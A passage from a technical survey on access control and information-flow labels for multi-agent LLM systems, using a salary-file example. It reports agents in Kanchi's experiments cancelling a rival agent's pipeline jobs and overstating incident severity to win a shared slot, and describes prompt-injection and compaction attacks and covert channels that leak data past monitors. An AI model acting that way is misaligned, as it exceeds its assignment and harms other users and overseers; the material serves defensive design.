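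The count of violations that remain under the source-anchored check overstates the problem, because no real user took part and the test software approved every request for confirmation, including requests to take reserved actions. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every request, at most 0.1% of tasks still contained a violation. Refusing everything lowered task completion by about one point or less in five configurations and by nearly six points with Sol throughout. Results with a real user would fall between these two extremes, and a user who approves everything without reading would get little protection.

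### Why the chain result does not refute attenuation

Attenuation worked as intended in these tests, with ordinary code discarding every attempt to widen a policy. The difficulty was deciding how far to narrow it. At each handoff, a language model proposed new restrictions based on the inherited policy, the subtask and the receiving agent's role, without access to the user's original request. If the subtask is "prepare the letters", the model has to predict whether a later agent will need the salary file. If it wrongly predicts that none will and removes the permission, no later agent on that branch can get it back.

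The rule for combining branches can make this worse because it keeps only what every branch allows. If one worker's policy covers only reading and another's covers only drafting, the combined policy covers neither.

A system can take the permissions for each subtask from a schema, a fixed description of what each type of task requires, instead of having a model guess how to narrow them at each handoff. People write and check the schema in advance. DelegateGuard's prototype partly does this, using a template for the first grant, and it let every harmless run finish. Tallam describes PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues that uses the task description to derive the tool calls each service should expect. PAuth completed all the harmless tasks in its tests. Neither system was tested on MasDrift's tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that narrow permissions need not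 block required work. In both systems, the protection depends on a trustworthy source for the policy.

MasDrift also contains no attackers, so it is a poor test of how well attenuation protects against them. The source-anchored check applies the same policy to every agent. If Ana's request covers reading the salary file, the mailing agent may read it too, which does no harm until an attacker uses a planted instruction to take control of that agent. A company could combine the two defences by checking every call against the original request and limiting each agent to what a schema lists for its subtask.

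### Agents that know the limit and cross it

Kanchi tested agents that had their limits in writing, so that nothing could get lost in a handoff. Two agents with the same underlying model shared a limited number of machines, and each had to release a piece of software before a deadline. Each used a pipeline, which is a series of automated steps such as building and testing. Both agents had a record of which pipeline belonged to whom, but the platform let each cancel the other's jobs. A program compared the log with this record and counted a crossing whenever an agent changed something in the other's pipeline.

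The experiment varied three things. It rewarded agents either for their own result or for how far they finished ahead of the other. It either included actions on the other pipeline in the list of options shown to the agent or left them out, although the tool always remained available. And it either stated what such an action would achieve or didn't. Under the competitive reward, an agent with score S against a rival with score S′ received

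R = 50 + (S − S′)/2,

so cancelling a job that would have earned the rival 100 points was worth 50. The table shows how many runs out of 52 contained a crossing.

| Reward for | Action on the other pipeline | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Finishing ahead | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
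| Finishing ahead | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions and written assignments in every row, so these can't explain the differences. A developer who shows agents every action they could technically take, perhaps just for convenience, may make violations more likely. The setting is artificial, though. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 runs, so Kanchi doesn't claim that agents gave up a workable honest strategy to interfere.

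Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed in 100 runs, including 20 on a version of the test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 had each crossed 9 times out of 10. The newer models mostly explained their refusals by citing harm or unfairness to the other agent, and only about 28% of the explanations mentioned whose resource it was. Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have realised it was being tested. A model that refuses because an action seems harmful may still take an unauthorised action that looks harmless, such as sending Ana's letters a day early.

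Kanchi then tried two defences in a second setting, where each agent had to resolve a security incident by a deadline and both needed the same slot for urgent cases. One was a monitor that refused any action on the other agent's incident, and the other was a small model that judged each call before it ran. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 24. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 and 14 of the runs. Both defences stopped every such crossing, but the monitor was certain to, because it refuses exactly what the experiment counts as a crossing. The more useful finding is that these missed deadlines fell to none with the monitor and one with the judge.

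That one missed deadline had a different cause. The slot went to the most severe incident, so an agent could get it by overstating the severity of its own incident. Neither defence blocked this, because setting that severity was part of the agent's assignment.

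## Shared context: tracking who may receive what

An agent can stay within its assignment and still give data to the wrong person, as the writing agent did when it put a salary into Ben's budget overview. Permission to read a file doesn't include permission to pass on its contents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that only allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. To control what happens after that, a system has to track where data came from as it moves.

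In a system of several agents, data moves through messages, shared memory, summaries of earlier work and tool calls. A cache may store the answer to Ana's question and return it when Ben asks something similar. Agents save reports to files, and logs record what the agents did and often how they reasoned. In the runs that *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* recorded, only messages and memory reads had a named recipient. When an agent writes a file or log, nobody knows who will open it, so any restriction has to stay attached to the data until someone opens it.

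### What passes between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data these channels carry. Its 1,000 tasks cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and half of them have no attacker. A typical task comes with 29 private fields, but the agents need only 3. Five models from 2024 did the tasks both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if a channel contained a field that the task didn't require.

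| Where the field appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Two agents leaked less data in their final answers than one agent did, but exposed more before reaching them. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, a message or memory entry leaked data but the final answer did not. An audit of final answers would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper gives 41.7% as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but that figure is a share of all two-agent runs.

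Attacks explain little of this leakage, because messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack. The setup matters more, since a smaller test of four popular frameworks, also without attacks, found leak rates of 28–35%.

AgentLeak also defines a leak strictly. If Ana asks about one salary and the retrieval agent sends the writing agent the whole table, that counts as a leak, even if Ana is allowed to read the whole table and nobody else ever sees the message. The rates therefore show how much unnecessary data agents pass around, rather than how often it reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it.

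Filtering only the final answer does not stop leaks through other channels. On a harder set of tasks, such a filter cut the leak rate in answers from 48% to 1%, but the internal leak rate stayed at 31%. In a separate test of 120 tasks, El Yagoubi and colleagues also filtered messages and memory writes. The internal leak rate fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received data they needed.

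*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* reused 485 of the AgentLeak tasks to test whether the agents' arrangement affects leaks. It ran them with the original two agents and with five larger teams, all using the model Qwen3-32B. The share of tasks with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the data reached different agents. A protected value reached an agent outside the original pair in 34–39% of tasks when one coordinator led six workers, in 43–48% with peers, and in 50–52% with a hierarchy of seven. Teams of four and ten peers had similar rates.

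In the study, the added agents had no permission to receive protected values, so any protected value that reached them counted as unauthorised. A company would presumably give a new agent the permissions its job requires, so the absolute rates are hard to apply elsewhere. The comparison between a coordinator with workers and a hierarchy of the same size is still informative.

The study also tested RECONS, a filter that looks for protected values in a message and checks whether the recipient may have them. It lowered the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% and let through 94.1% of authorised disclosures. Removing every protected value, whoever the recipient was, lowered the unauthorised rate to 28.3% but let through only 20.5% of authorised disclosures. Checking the recipient therefore made the filter far more useful and only slightly less safe. With RECONS, 95.5% of the remaining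 failures happened because it didn't recognise the protected value in the text.

### Labels and how they combine

A system that records where text came from doesn't have to recognise anything in it. The labels in Fides do this for a single agent, and the same rules work for messages and shared memory. Let R(x) be the set of people who may receive x. For Ana and Ben,

R(handbook) = {Ana, Ben} and R(salary file) = {Ana}.

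If an agent produces y from x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then y may go only to people who may receive all of them:

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ).

A summary of both files therefore has the label {Ana}. The monitor allows y to go to a set of people V only if

V ⊆ R(y).

An agent's context also has a label. *SPA* (2026) explains that in Fides, this label combines the labels of everything the model has seen. It covers the whole context because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a sentence the model wrote. Once the writing agent has read the salary file, everything it writes in that context, even a greeting, has the label {Ana}.

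With these rules, the running example goes differently.

| Step | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The retrieval agent fetches the salary file for Ana | {Ana} |
| 2 | It hands the passages to the writing agent | {Ana} |
| 3 | The writing agent drafts Ana's summary and saves a note about it | {Ana} |
| 4 | The next day, the retrieval agent fetches the handbook for Ben | {Ana, Ben} |
| 5 | The writing agent starts a new context for Ben, and the monitor withholds the note | {Ana, Ben} |
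| 6 | The writing agent drafts Ben's overview from the handbook | {Ana, Ben} |

The labels also stop the email to "the team", because {Ana, Ben} is not a subset of {Ana}.

The proof holds for any number of agents. Each intersection can only keep or narrow the set of permitted recipients, as with permissions along a chain of delegation, so if y comes from a source s through any number of summaries, notes and messages, then R(y) ⊆ R(s). The monitor sends y only to people in R(y), so everyone who receives y may also receive s. The proof assumes that the labels on the sources are correct, that every channel carries them and that software outside the models computes the intersections. An important limit is that it covers only the text that people receive.

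Labels fail if the system infers them from a text's wording. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses the term semantic laundering for a rewrite that drops a restriction but keeps the meaning. In its example, a note about a bug in the confidential "Project Titan" becomes a note about a flagship project, and then one about improved login security. A program that searches for the word "Titan" finds nothing in the last version. Under the intersection rule, the last version keeps the first version's label because it was derived from that version. AgentLeak suggests that such rewrites matter in practice, since about 82% of the leaks its detectors classified were paraphrases.

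### Labels in a shared memory

Liu's memory system applies these rules to a store shared by many conversations, and it kept forbidden items out of all 200,000 test contexts. It labels each new item with the set of people present when it was recorded. An item enters a context only if everyone in the current conversation is on its label. If the system can't determine who was present when something was said, it doesn't store it. If it can't determine who is present now, it supplies only public items.

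An agent may summarise a conversation with Ana and another with the whole staff. Liu allows it to save a separate summary for each audience, so that Ben can still use the second one. If the material can't be separated, only people allowed to receive all of it may receive the combined summary. If the system no longer has a record of where some of the material came from, it saves nothing.

For the people entitled to use the memory, the access labels raised the share of relevant items that appeared among the first five results by about 30 percentage points. The labels did this by removing the planted facts about other people from the search, so a memory with fewer such facts would gain less.

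In Liu's system, the monitor decides when someone reads an item. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) moves the decision to before an item leaves memory and bases it on the plan of which agents will pass results to which. In the stricter mode, an item enters the workflow only if everyone further along the plan may receive it. If Ana's summary will go to the mailing agent and then to Ben, the writing agent never gets the salary figures. In the more permissive mode, the writing agent gets them, and software removes them from its message to the mailing agent. This preserves more of the work, but the software must recognise the figures again in the message.

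Wu and colleagues tested both modes on 144 small workflows, each with four agents, one or two of them controlled by an attacker. Their baseline judged each transfer by what the recipient already knew but ignored where the data would go next. Looking ahead reduced unauthorised disclosures by 85.8–94.1% compared with this baseline and kept 93.6–96.1% of the baseline's accuracy on the tasks. The method assumes that the plan doesn't change during the task, which may not hold for an orchestrator that chooses the next step after each result. It also doesn't cover data that an agent hides in a permitted message.

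### A leak through a missing note

Labels can themselves leak data when they change automatically, even if every check works correctly. This problem requires at least two agents.

Suppose a status agent sends Ben a note at five o'clock every day to confirm that the handbook is up to date. The status agent's label is {Ana, Ben}. A pay agent works for Ana and has read the salary file, so its label is {Ana}. If the pay agent sends the status agent a message, the status agent's label automatically narrows to {Ana}. Now suppose the pay agent sends a message only if the head of sales earns more than 100,000.

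| Event | Salary is 90,000 | Salary is 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The pay agent decides whether to send a message | It stays silent | It sends a message |
| The status agent's label at five o'clock | {Ana, Ben} | {Ana} |
| The status agent tries to write to Ben | The monitor allows it | The monitor refuses |
| Ben checks his messages | The note is there | The note is missing |

If Ben knows the arrangement, he learns whether the salary is above 100,000, even though he never receives any text that came from the salary file and the monitor correctly refused a note from an agent that had read a message about it. Noninterference fails because what Ben observes differs between the two versions of the data. The pay agent needn't be malicious, since it might have instructions to alert other agents when a salary exceeds its band.

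Researchers found this leak in operating systems long before LLM agents existed. Asbestos, a research system from 2005, put labels on processes (running programs). When a process received a message, Asbestos automatically combined the sender's label with the receiver's. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues describe the weakness in their own system in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*. Two processes each send a regular signal to an observer. A third process, which holds a secret bit, sends a message to one of the two, and the observer learns the bit by seeing which signal stops.

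Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show how to scale up this leak. To leak a secret of n bits, the receiver starts n helpers with unrestricted labels. The sender messages helper i if bit i is 0 and does nothing if it is 1. After a fixed time, every helper that received no message reports a 1, and the receiver fills in the rest with zeros, so all n bits arrive in one round. Asbestos could start helpers fast enough for the leak to reach kilobits per second. LLM agents are far slower, but a salary takes few bits to encode. With 17 workers, an orchestrator could learn any whole-number salary up to 131,071 in a single round.

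### When a changing label is safe

A label that changes during a run doesn't always leak information. Suppose a single agent starts with the label {Ana, Ben} and can choose to open the salary file, which tightens its label to {Ana}. Compare two versions of the data that differ only in the salary. Until the agent opens the file, it sees the same things in both versions, so at any given point it is equally likely to open the file in either. Once it has opened the file, it can't write to Ben in either version. Ben is therefore equally likely to get a note in both versions, so he can't learn anything about the salary from not getting one.

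The argument works because the agent decides to tighten its label before it sees the secret. In the two-agent example, the pay agent, which has already read the salary, makes that decision for the status agent.

One repair is to let an agent receive restricted data only if it has opted in beforehand. In Flume, the system that Krohn and Tromer analyse, a process changes its label only by its own explicit request. If the status agent followed this rule, it would have to choose before knowing whether the pay agent had anything to send. If it opts in, Ben gets no note, whatever the salary is. If it doesn't, no message from the pay agent reaches it, and Ben gets his note whatever the salary is. The system also has to withhold the message without telling the status agent, because a notice would reveal the same bit.

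The other repair is to fix labels in advance. The company could run one status agent for Ben's work that never receives salary data, and another for Ana's. HiStar, a successor to Asbestos, combines both repairs. As Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues describe in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, it fixes the labels of files and other stored objects when a program creates them. Only a thread, the part of a program that is running, can change its label, and it must do so itself. To read a secret file, a thread first tightens its own label, up to a limit called its clearance.

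Such leaks may not be inherent in every system that checks changing labels at run time, although Efstathopoulos and colleagues thought they were. Flume's labels also change, yet Krohn and Tromer prove noninterference for a mathematical model of it. Flume does not, however, change labels automatically when a process receives a message.

In shared memory, a note's label can carry information too. Suppose an agent reads the salary, then overwrites a note that Ben could see, and the memory automatically restricts the note to Ana. Ben can no longer open it, which tells him something about what the agent did. Zeldovich and colleagues (2011) point out that a refused read reveals something about an object's label, which is one reason HiStar fixes these labels. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) allows more flexibility by giving each label its own label, which records who may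 learn it. An agent that has read the salary may not change a note's label if Ben can see that label. The paper extends this rule to programs whose parts run at the same time.

In the version of Fides that tracks labels, the context's label tightens with every message the model reads. This is reasonable for one agent that chooses its own tool calls. But if a company gave several agents the same rule and let them message each other freely, it would recreate the weakness in Asbestos.

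None of these repairs covers timing leaks. Krohn and Tromer's model leaves out the processor, memory and network, and Zeldovich and colleagues say they don't know how to stop programs from leaking data through response times. If the pay agent and the status agent use the same model server, the pay agent could still delay Ben's note by keeping the server busy.

### When a summary replaces the user's request

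Labels can also record who wrote a piece of text. This matters when a session gets too long for the model's context and the software replaces earlier messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The user's words, the documents and any planted text then end up in one passage that a model wrote.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how compaction affects Progent, a system that derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. Progent treats the latest user message as the request. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted the compaction summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded. A summary could therefore change what the agent was allowed to do.

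In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then derives a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account. It enforces this policy correctly, but the policy no longer comes from the user.

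Strong models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious when they wrote summaries, but they rarely marked false facts. In another test, the user gave the account for the rent, a planted notice gave a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay. Policies derived from a strong model's summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another. Policies derived from the user's own words never did. A policy that names no recipient can allow a payment to anyone, and 41% of the banking runs still allowed the attacker's transfer when the summariser was told to leave out account numbers.

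Fei and colleagues prove that no better summary or detector can fully solve this. Take a record that contains an account number. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the authorising program reads if a legitimate source wrote the record, and P_A the distribution if an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the program admits a payment to the account in each case. Then

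p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The program's decision depends only on the text it reads, so it can't treat the two cases more differently than the texts themselves differ. If the attacker copies the format of a real invoice perfectly, the distance is zero, and the program admits the forged account as often as a real one.

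The solution is to keep the user's words separate from the summary. In the researchers' design, trusted software adds a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives, using a secret key, as macaroons do. After compaction, the agent reads the summary, but the program that derives permissions receives only the user's original messages. It checks that the list is complete and in order, so an attacker can't repeat an old request or hide a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent isn't allowed to take any action. In 40 attacked runs with this design, no attacker's action succeeded.

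The design can't help if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account an invoice gives, because the account then comes from the invoice. The company has to authenticate the invoice's sender instead. Progent's own integrations also derive the policy only once per session, so they don't have this particular problem. Fei and colleagues derived a new policy for each request because agents completed 12% of later tasks with a fixed policy and 68% with updated ones.

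In a team, compaction also affects who may receive data. If the writing agent has read the salary file, the summary of its session needs the label {Ana}. Software that treats the summary as an ordinary user message would lose this label unless it carries the label over separately.

### When labels leave no recipients

The intersection rule can only shrink the set of recipients. Suppose Carl, a manager, also uses the system, and the writing agent reads three notes with the labels {Ana, Ben}, {Ben, Carl} and {Ana, Carl}. Each note has two permitted readers, but

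{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ana, Carl} = ∅,

so the agent can't send its draft to anyone. Asbestos's designers had the same difficulty with web servers, which would quickly collect data from several users and then be unable to reply to any of them. Their solution was to keep a separate private state for each user within the same process. For agents, this means a separate context for each user or task.

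*AgentKernel* (2026) reports that combining labels over a whole session makes most of an agent's memory unusable, so it labels each memory item separately. This keeps stored items available for later tasks, but it doesn't help if one answer requires several items, because the model reads them together.

Another approach gives the restricted work to a second agent. In *APPA* (2026), an agent can have a child agent read the salary file. Only the child's label tightens, and the parent can still write to Ben until it accepts the child's result. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a similar separation for untrusted text and lets the subagent keep using tools within its label's limits. But if the parent waits for the child before writing to Ben, how long the note is delayed can depend on the salary, and a child that never finishes can block the note. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control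 in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) identifies this channel in ordinary programs, but its guarantee does not cover it.

Costa and colleagues describe a less restrictive method, from Siddiqui and others, that tries to identify the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone. The new reply was about as useful and could have a less strict label. However, the program that chooses the messages has read all of them, so its choice may depend on the salary.

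### Releasing data on purpose

Some tasks can't avoid the restriction, because their purpose is to tell people something derived from restricted data. The pay range in the job adverts, for example, has the label {Ana} until somebody declassifies it. The whole system's security then depends on whoever is allowed to declassify data.

Flume separates the right to restrict data from the right to release it. Any process may read a protected file if it first accepts the restriction, but only a process that holds the matching release right can remove that restriction. If a draft contains protected data from both HR and finance, both have to agree before it becomes public, so neither can release the other's data by accident.

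Keeping the trusted part small helps. HiStar's designers wanted to use a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code without trusting it to keep users' files private. They labelled the files so that the scanner could read them but send nothing out, and wrote a 110-line program that passed on the scan result. Only the short program could release anything, so only it had to be correct. The program that calculates the pay range for the adverts would have the same role. Efstathopoulos and colleagues also limit what each release program can do. An attacker who takes over one that is serving Ana can expose her data but nobody else's.

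A fixed program can't handle every report that Ana might want to share, so a person often has to decide. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each approval to the exact text, the recipient and the versions of the sources, and lets the agent use it only once, so the agent can't get approval for one message and send another. But the person still has to understand what the text reveals, and the employee who approved the meeting on 7 May saw nothing unusual in the date.

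A language model shouldn't make this decision by itself either, since text in its context may influence the result. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may point to passages that bear on a release, but its explanation can't authorise one, and fixed conditions must also hold. A monitor like DelegateGuard can't catch a bad decision because it doesn't examine content.

Each release in Liu's memory system applies to one item and one group of people. If a note's label is {Ana, Carl} and Ana later grants access to {Ana, Ben}, the note may appear in a conversation between Ana and Ben, but not in one between Ben and Carl. A summary of the note doesn't inherit the grant, so Ana has to approve its release separately. If she withdraws the grant, the next model call for Ben will not include the note.

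## Permitted pieces that combine into something forbidden

A label or a grant decides whether a person may receive a particular item. Ben may be entitled to every item he receives and still work out something the company wants to keep from him. Suppose HR publishes the average pay of each department every month. In March, the five people in sales earn 74,000 on average. Then the head of sales leaves, and in April the other four earn 62,500 on average. If nobody else's pay has changed, Ben can calculate what the head of sales earned:

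5 × 74,000 − 4 × 62,500 = 120,000.

HR authorised both releases, and neither average reveals the salary by itself. Combining permitted items to learn something that none of them reveals alone is called aggregation. In Ben's budget overview, by contrast, a single message contained the forbidden figure, and a monitor could have stopped it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, makes a similar distinction between secrets that someone can deduce from one response and those that require two or more.

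Tallam traces the problem to statistical databases and to the handling of classified information, where it is known as the mosaic effect, and considers it unsolved in the general case. Agents make it harder because a neural network combines the pieces, perhaps without anyone knowing in advance which sources it will use. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, identify limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in current authorisation systems.

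### Two random bits that reveal a secret

The smallest example needs two agents and two bits. Let s be 1 if the head of sales earns more than 100,000 and 0 otherwise. Let r be the result of a fair coin flip, independent of s. The operation ⊕, called exclusive-or, gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. One agent sends Ben s ⊕ r, and another sends him r.

| s | r | First agent sends s ⊕ r | Second agent sends r | Ben combines the two with ⊕ |
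|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the salary is, each agent sends 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent therefore satisfies noninterference by itself, even the strict version that requires the same output probabilities for every salary. But Ben can always recover the salary s by XORing the two messages, because s ⊕ r ⊕ r = s. The leak depends on both agents using the same coin flip r, which a proof about either agent alone can't cover.

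Labels would stop this leak, because the first agent's message comes partly from the salary file and so has the label {Ana}, however random it looks. They don't help with the published averages, because HR has released both to everyone.

The disclosure guarantee doesn't help with the averages either. It compares two versions of the data that agree on everything Ben may read. If he may read both averages, any two such versions also agree on what the head of sales earned, so there is no difference to detect and the guarantee holds, even though Ben learns the salary. The fault is in the policy, which permits each average and has no rule about reading both.

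### Harmless facts that identify a person

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives more realistic cases. In one, the first agent has the name that goes with each customer number, the second has each customer's medical purchases, and the third has the conditions listed in insurance claims. Someone who questions all three learns that a customer named John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. They can infer that he is probably checking himself for heart trouble, although no agent has a record of that.

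In another case, the questioner wants to know who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Separate agents hold the flight lists, the payment methods, the employees' personal details and the approvals. Together, their answers identify Jane Smith from marketing, who travelled on a company voucher.

### The Chinese Wall policy

Financial firms faced a version of this problem before they had agents. An analyst who has seen one oil company's plans shouldn't advise its competitor. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalised this practice by making what people may read depend on what they have already read.

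They group files by company and group competing companies into conflict classes. Write y(o) for the company that file o belongs to and x(o) for its conflict class. A user may read o only if every file o′ that the user has already read satisfies

x(o′) ≠ x(o) or y(o′) = y(o).

A new analyst may open any file. After reading about Oil Company A, the analyst may still read about a bank but not about Oil Company B. An analyst who starts with Oil Company B may not then read about Oil Company A. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because whether a request is allowed depends on what the analyst has already read. If the company put the March and April averages in one conflict class, Ben could have whichever he asked for first, but not both.

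Data can also get around the wall through a third file. One analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's file, and a colleague who works for Oil Company B reads them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's files only if they can't read any other company's confidential data. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objects that an analyst with two clients could then write nothing. He instead keeps the history for the person and gives each running program a fixed label, so the analyst can serve both clients in separate programs. For agents, this would mean one context per client and one history per person.

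### Why each agent's own history is too short

Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate history for each combination of user and program, because a user could then read both competitors' files by opening them in different programs. Agents with separate histories have the same problem. If Ben asks one agent for the March average and another for the April average, each agent's history contains only one half of the forbidden pair, so both agents answer.

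The company therefore has to record what Ben has received from all its agents and what each agent has received from the others. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply may bring related trading information into the advisory agent's context, which already holds the deal data, although neither agent has broken a rule. The paper's monitor checks a record shared by all agents, because no single agent's history contains the violation.

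Even a shared record doesn't cover conversations between people. If Ben gets one average and his colleague Carl gets the other, they can compare them over lunch. Sandhu accepts this limit and argues that a firm has to trust its consultants not to make such comparisons.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

The Agentic Principal Chain, which Muruaga published in August 2026, is the most developed treatment of forbidden combinations for agents. It extends the intersection rule for delegated permissions. Software outside the agents records what all the agents in a session have done and checks each new action against that record.

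Every agent has a scope

S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. When an agent delegates a task, the software combines its scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

An agent in a delegation chain has only the permissions that it shares with every agent before it, and it inherits all of their prohibitions. For example, if the delegating agent may not both read salaries and post to the website, no agent further down the chain can remove that restriction.

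Muruaga's first theorem is that the damage within an agent's reach can't grow along a chain. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1 for the harm its misuse could cause. Agent i has a ceiling βᵢ, of which cᵢ is already used up, including what earlier agents in the chain have used. The resources it can reach are

BRᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − cᵢ}.

The proof compares an agent with the one before it. Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁, because permissions intersect. Ceilings can only fall, so βᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁. Each agent inherits what has been used, so cᵢ ≥ cᵢ₋₁. It follows that

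βᵢ − cᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁ − cᵢ₋₁.

Any resource that fits within the smaller allowance also fits within the larger one, so BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁. By induction, no agent can reach a resource that the first agent cannot.

By default, the ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value at each handoff. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. If the first agent's ceiling is 0.8 and nothing has been used, it can reach all three. The second agent's ceiling is 0.56, which excludes the customer record, and the third agent's is 0.392, which leaves only the calendar entry.

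The theorem compares agents along one chain. It doesn't limit the total damage that ten workers under one orchestrator could do. Limiting that total again requires a shared count.

### The composition theorem

The second theorem concerns X, the list of prohibited pairs of action types. If X contains, for each prohibited outcome, a pair that the outcome requires, then no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome.

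To prove this, suppose that some sequence did. It would contain both actions of a pair in X. When the monitor checked the later action, the earlier one was already on the record, so the monitor would have refused the later one. This contradicts the assumption that it allowed both.

The theorem assumes that the list is complete, that the monitor decides on one action at a time, and that the list stays fixed during a session. A company can exempt a task that needs a prohibited pair, but only before the session starts, and the theorem then covers only the remaining pairs. Some attacks need three steps. For example, an agent could read a confidential file, copy it into an ordinary document and send that document to a colleague. The model can also prohibit ordered sequences like this one, and the proof is much the same.

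The theorem is about types of action, so its usefulness depends on how finely the company divides them. Muruaga's tests use types such as reading, writing and sending. Rules based on these types can stop an agent from sending out a file it has read, but both of Ben's averages would count as the same type. To stop him from getting both, the company would need a separate type for each release.

The record also starts empty in every session. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants that an adversary who knew the system might use, and the only one that succeeded did the reading in one session and the sending in another. Ben's averages are published a month apart, so he would probably ask for them in different sessions anyway.

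### Test results and the cost to ordinary work

Muruaga used InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which planted text is meant to make an agent misuse a tool. Without running a model, a program checked whether the monitor would block the attacker's tool if the agent obeyed the planted text.

| List of prohibited pairs | Data theft that succeeded | Direct harm that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 100% |
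| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% |

Stealing data requires both a read and a send, so the theorem already implies that no theft succeeds when the list of forbidden pairs is complete. The result with one pair missing is more informative, because it shows how quickly the protection fails when the list is incomplete. The direct harm that got past a complete list consisted of single permitted actions, which no rule about combinations can block.

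On AgentDojo, Muruaga ran 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one so that the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. The monitor reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero in all four sets of tasks. The success rate also fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for deletions and similar destruction, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries. These last two reductions came from a separate check that each action fits the task the user declared.

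Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14, the attacker's action was of the same type as one the user's task required. The other four deleted files, and succeeded because the list didn't include reading followed by deleting. The list for those office tasks had scored 100% for completeness on Muruaga's own measure. That measure counts only outcomes the author thought to prohibit, so it can't detect any the author overlooked.

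The monitor also blocked legitimate work. In 949 combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave that approval. With approval, completion did not fall on the travel tasks but fell by 13 points on the Slack tasks. AgentDojo uses a single agent, so the evidence for several agents comes from 99 scripted chains of two to eight handoffs. The monitor made the intended decisions in all of these chains.

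### Two approvals at the same moment

The proof relies on the earlier action already being on the record when the monitor checks the later one. This condition can fail when two agents work at the same time. Suppose the company gives each average its own action type, prohibits the pair and keeps one record for Ben. If Ben asks two agents at once, one for each average, the monitor may check both actions before either is on the record, and so allow both.

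| Step | Request for the March average | Request for the April average | Ben's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor reads the record | | Empty |
| 2 | | The monitor reads the record | Empty |
| 3 | The monitor allows the release | | Empty |
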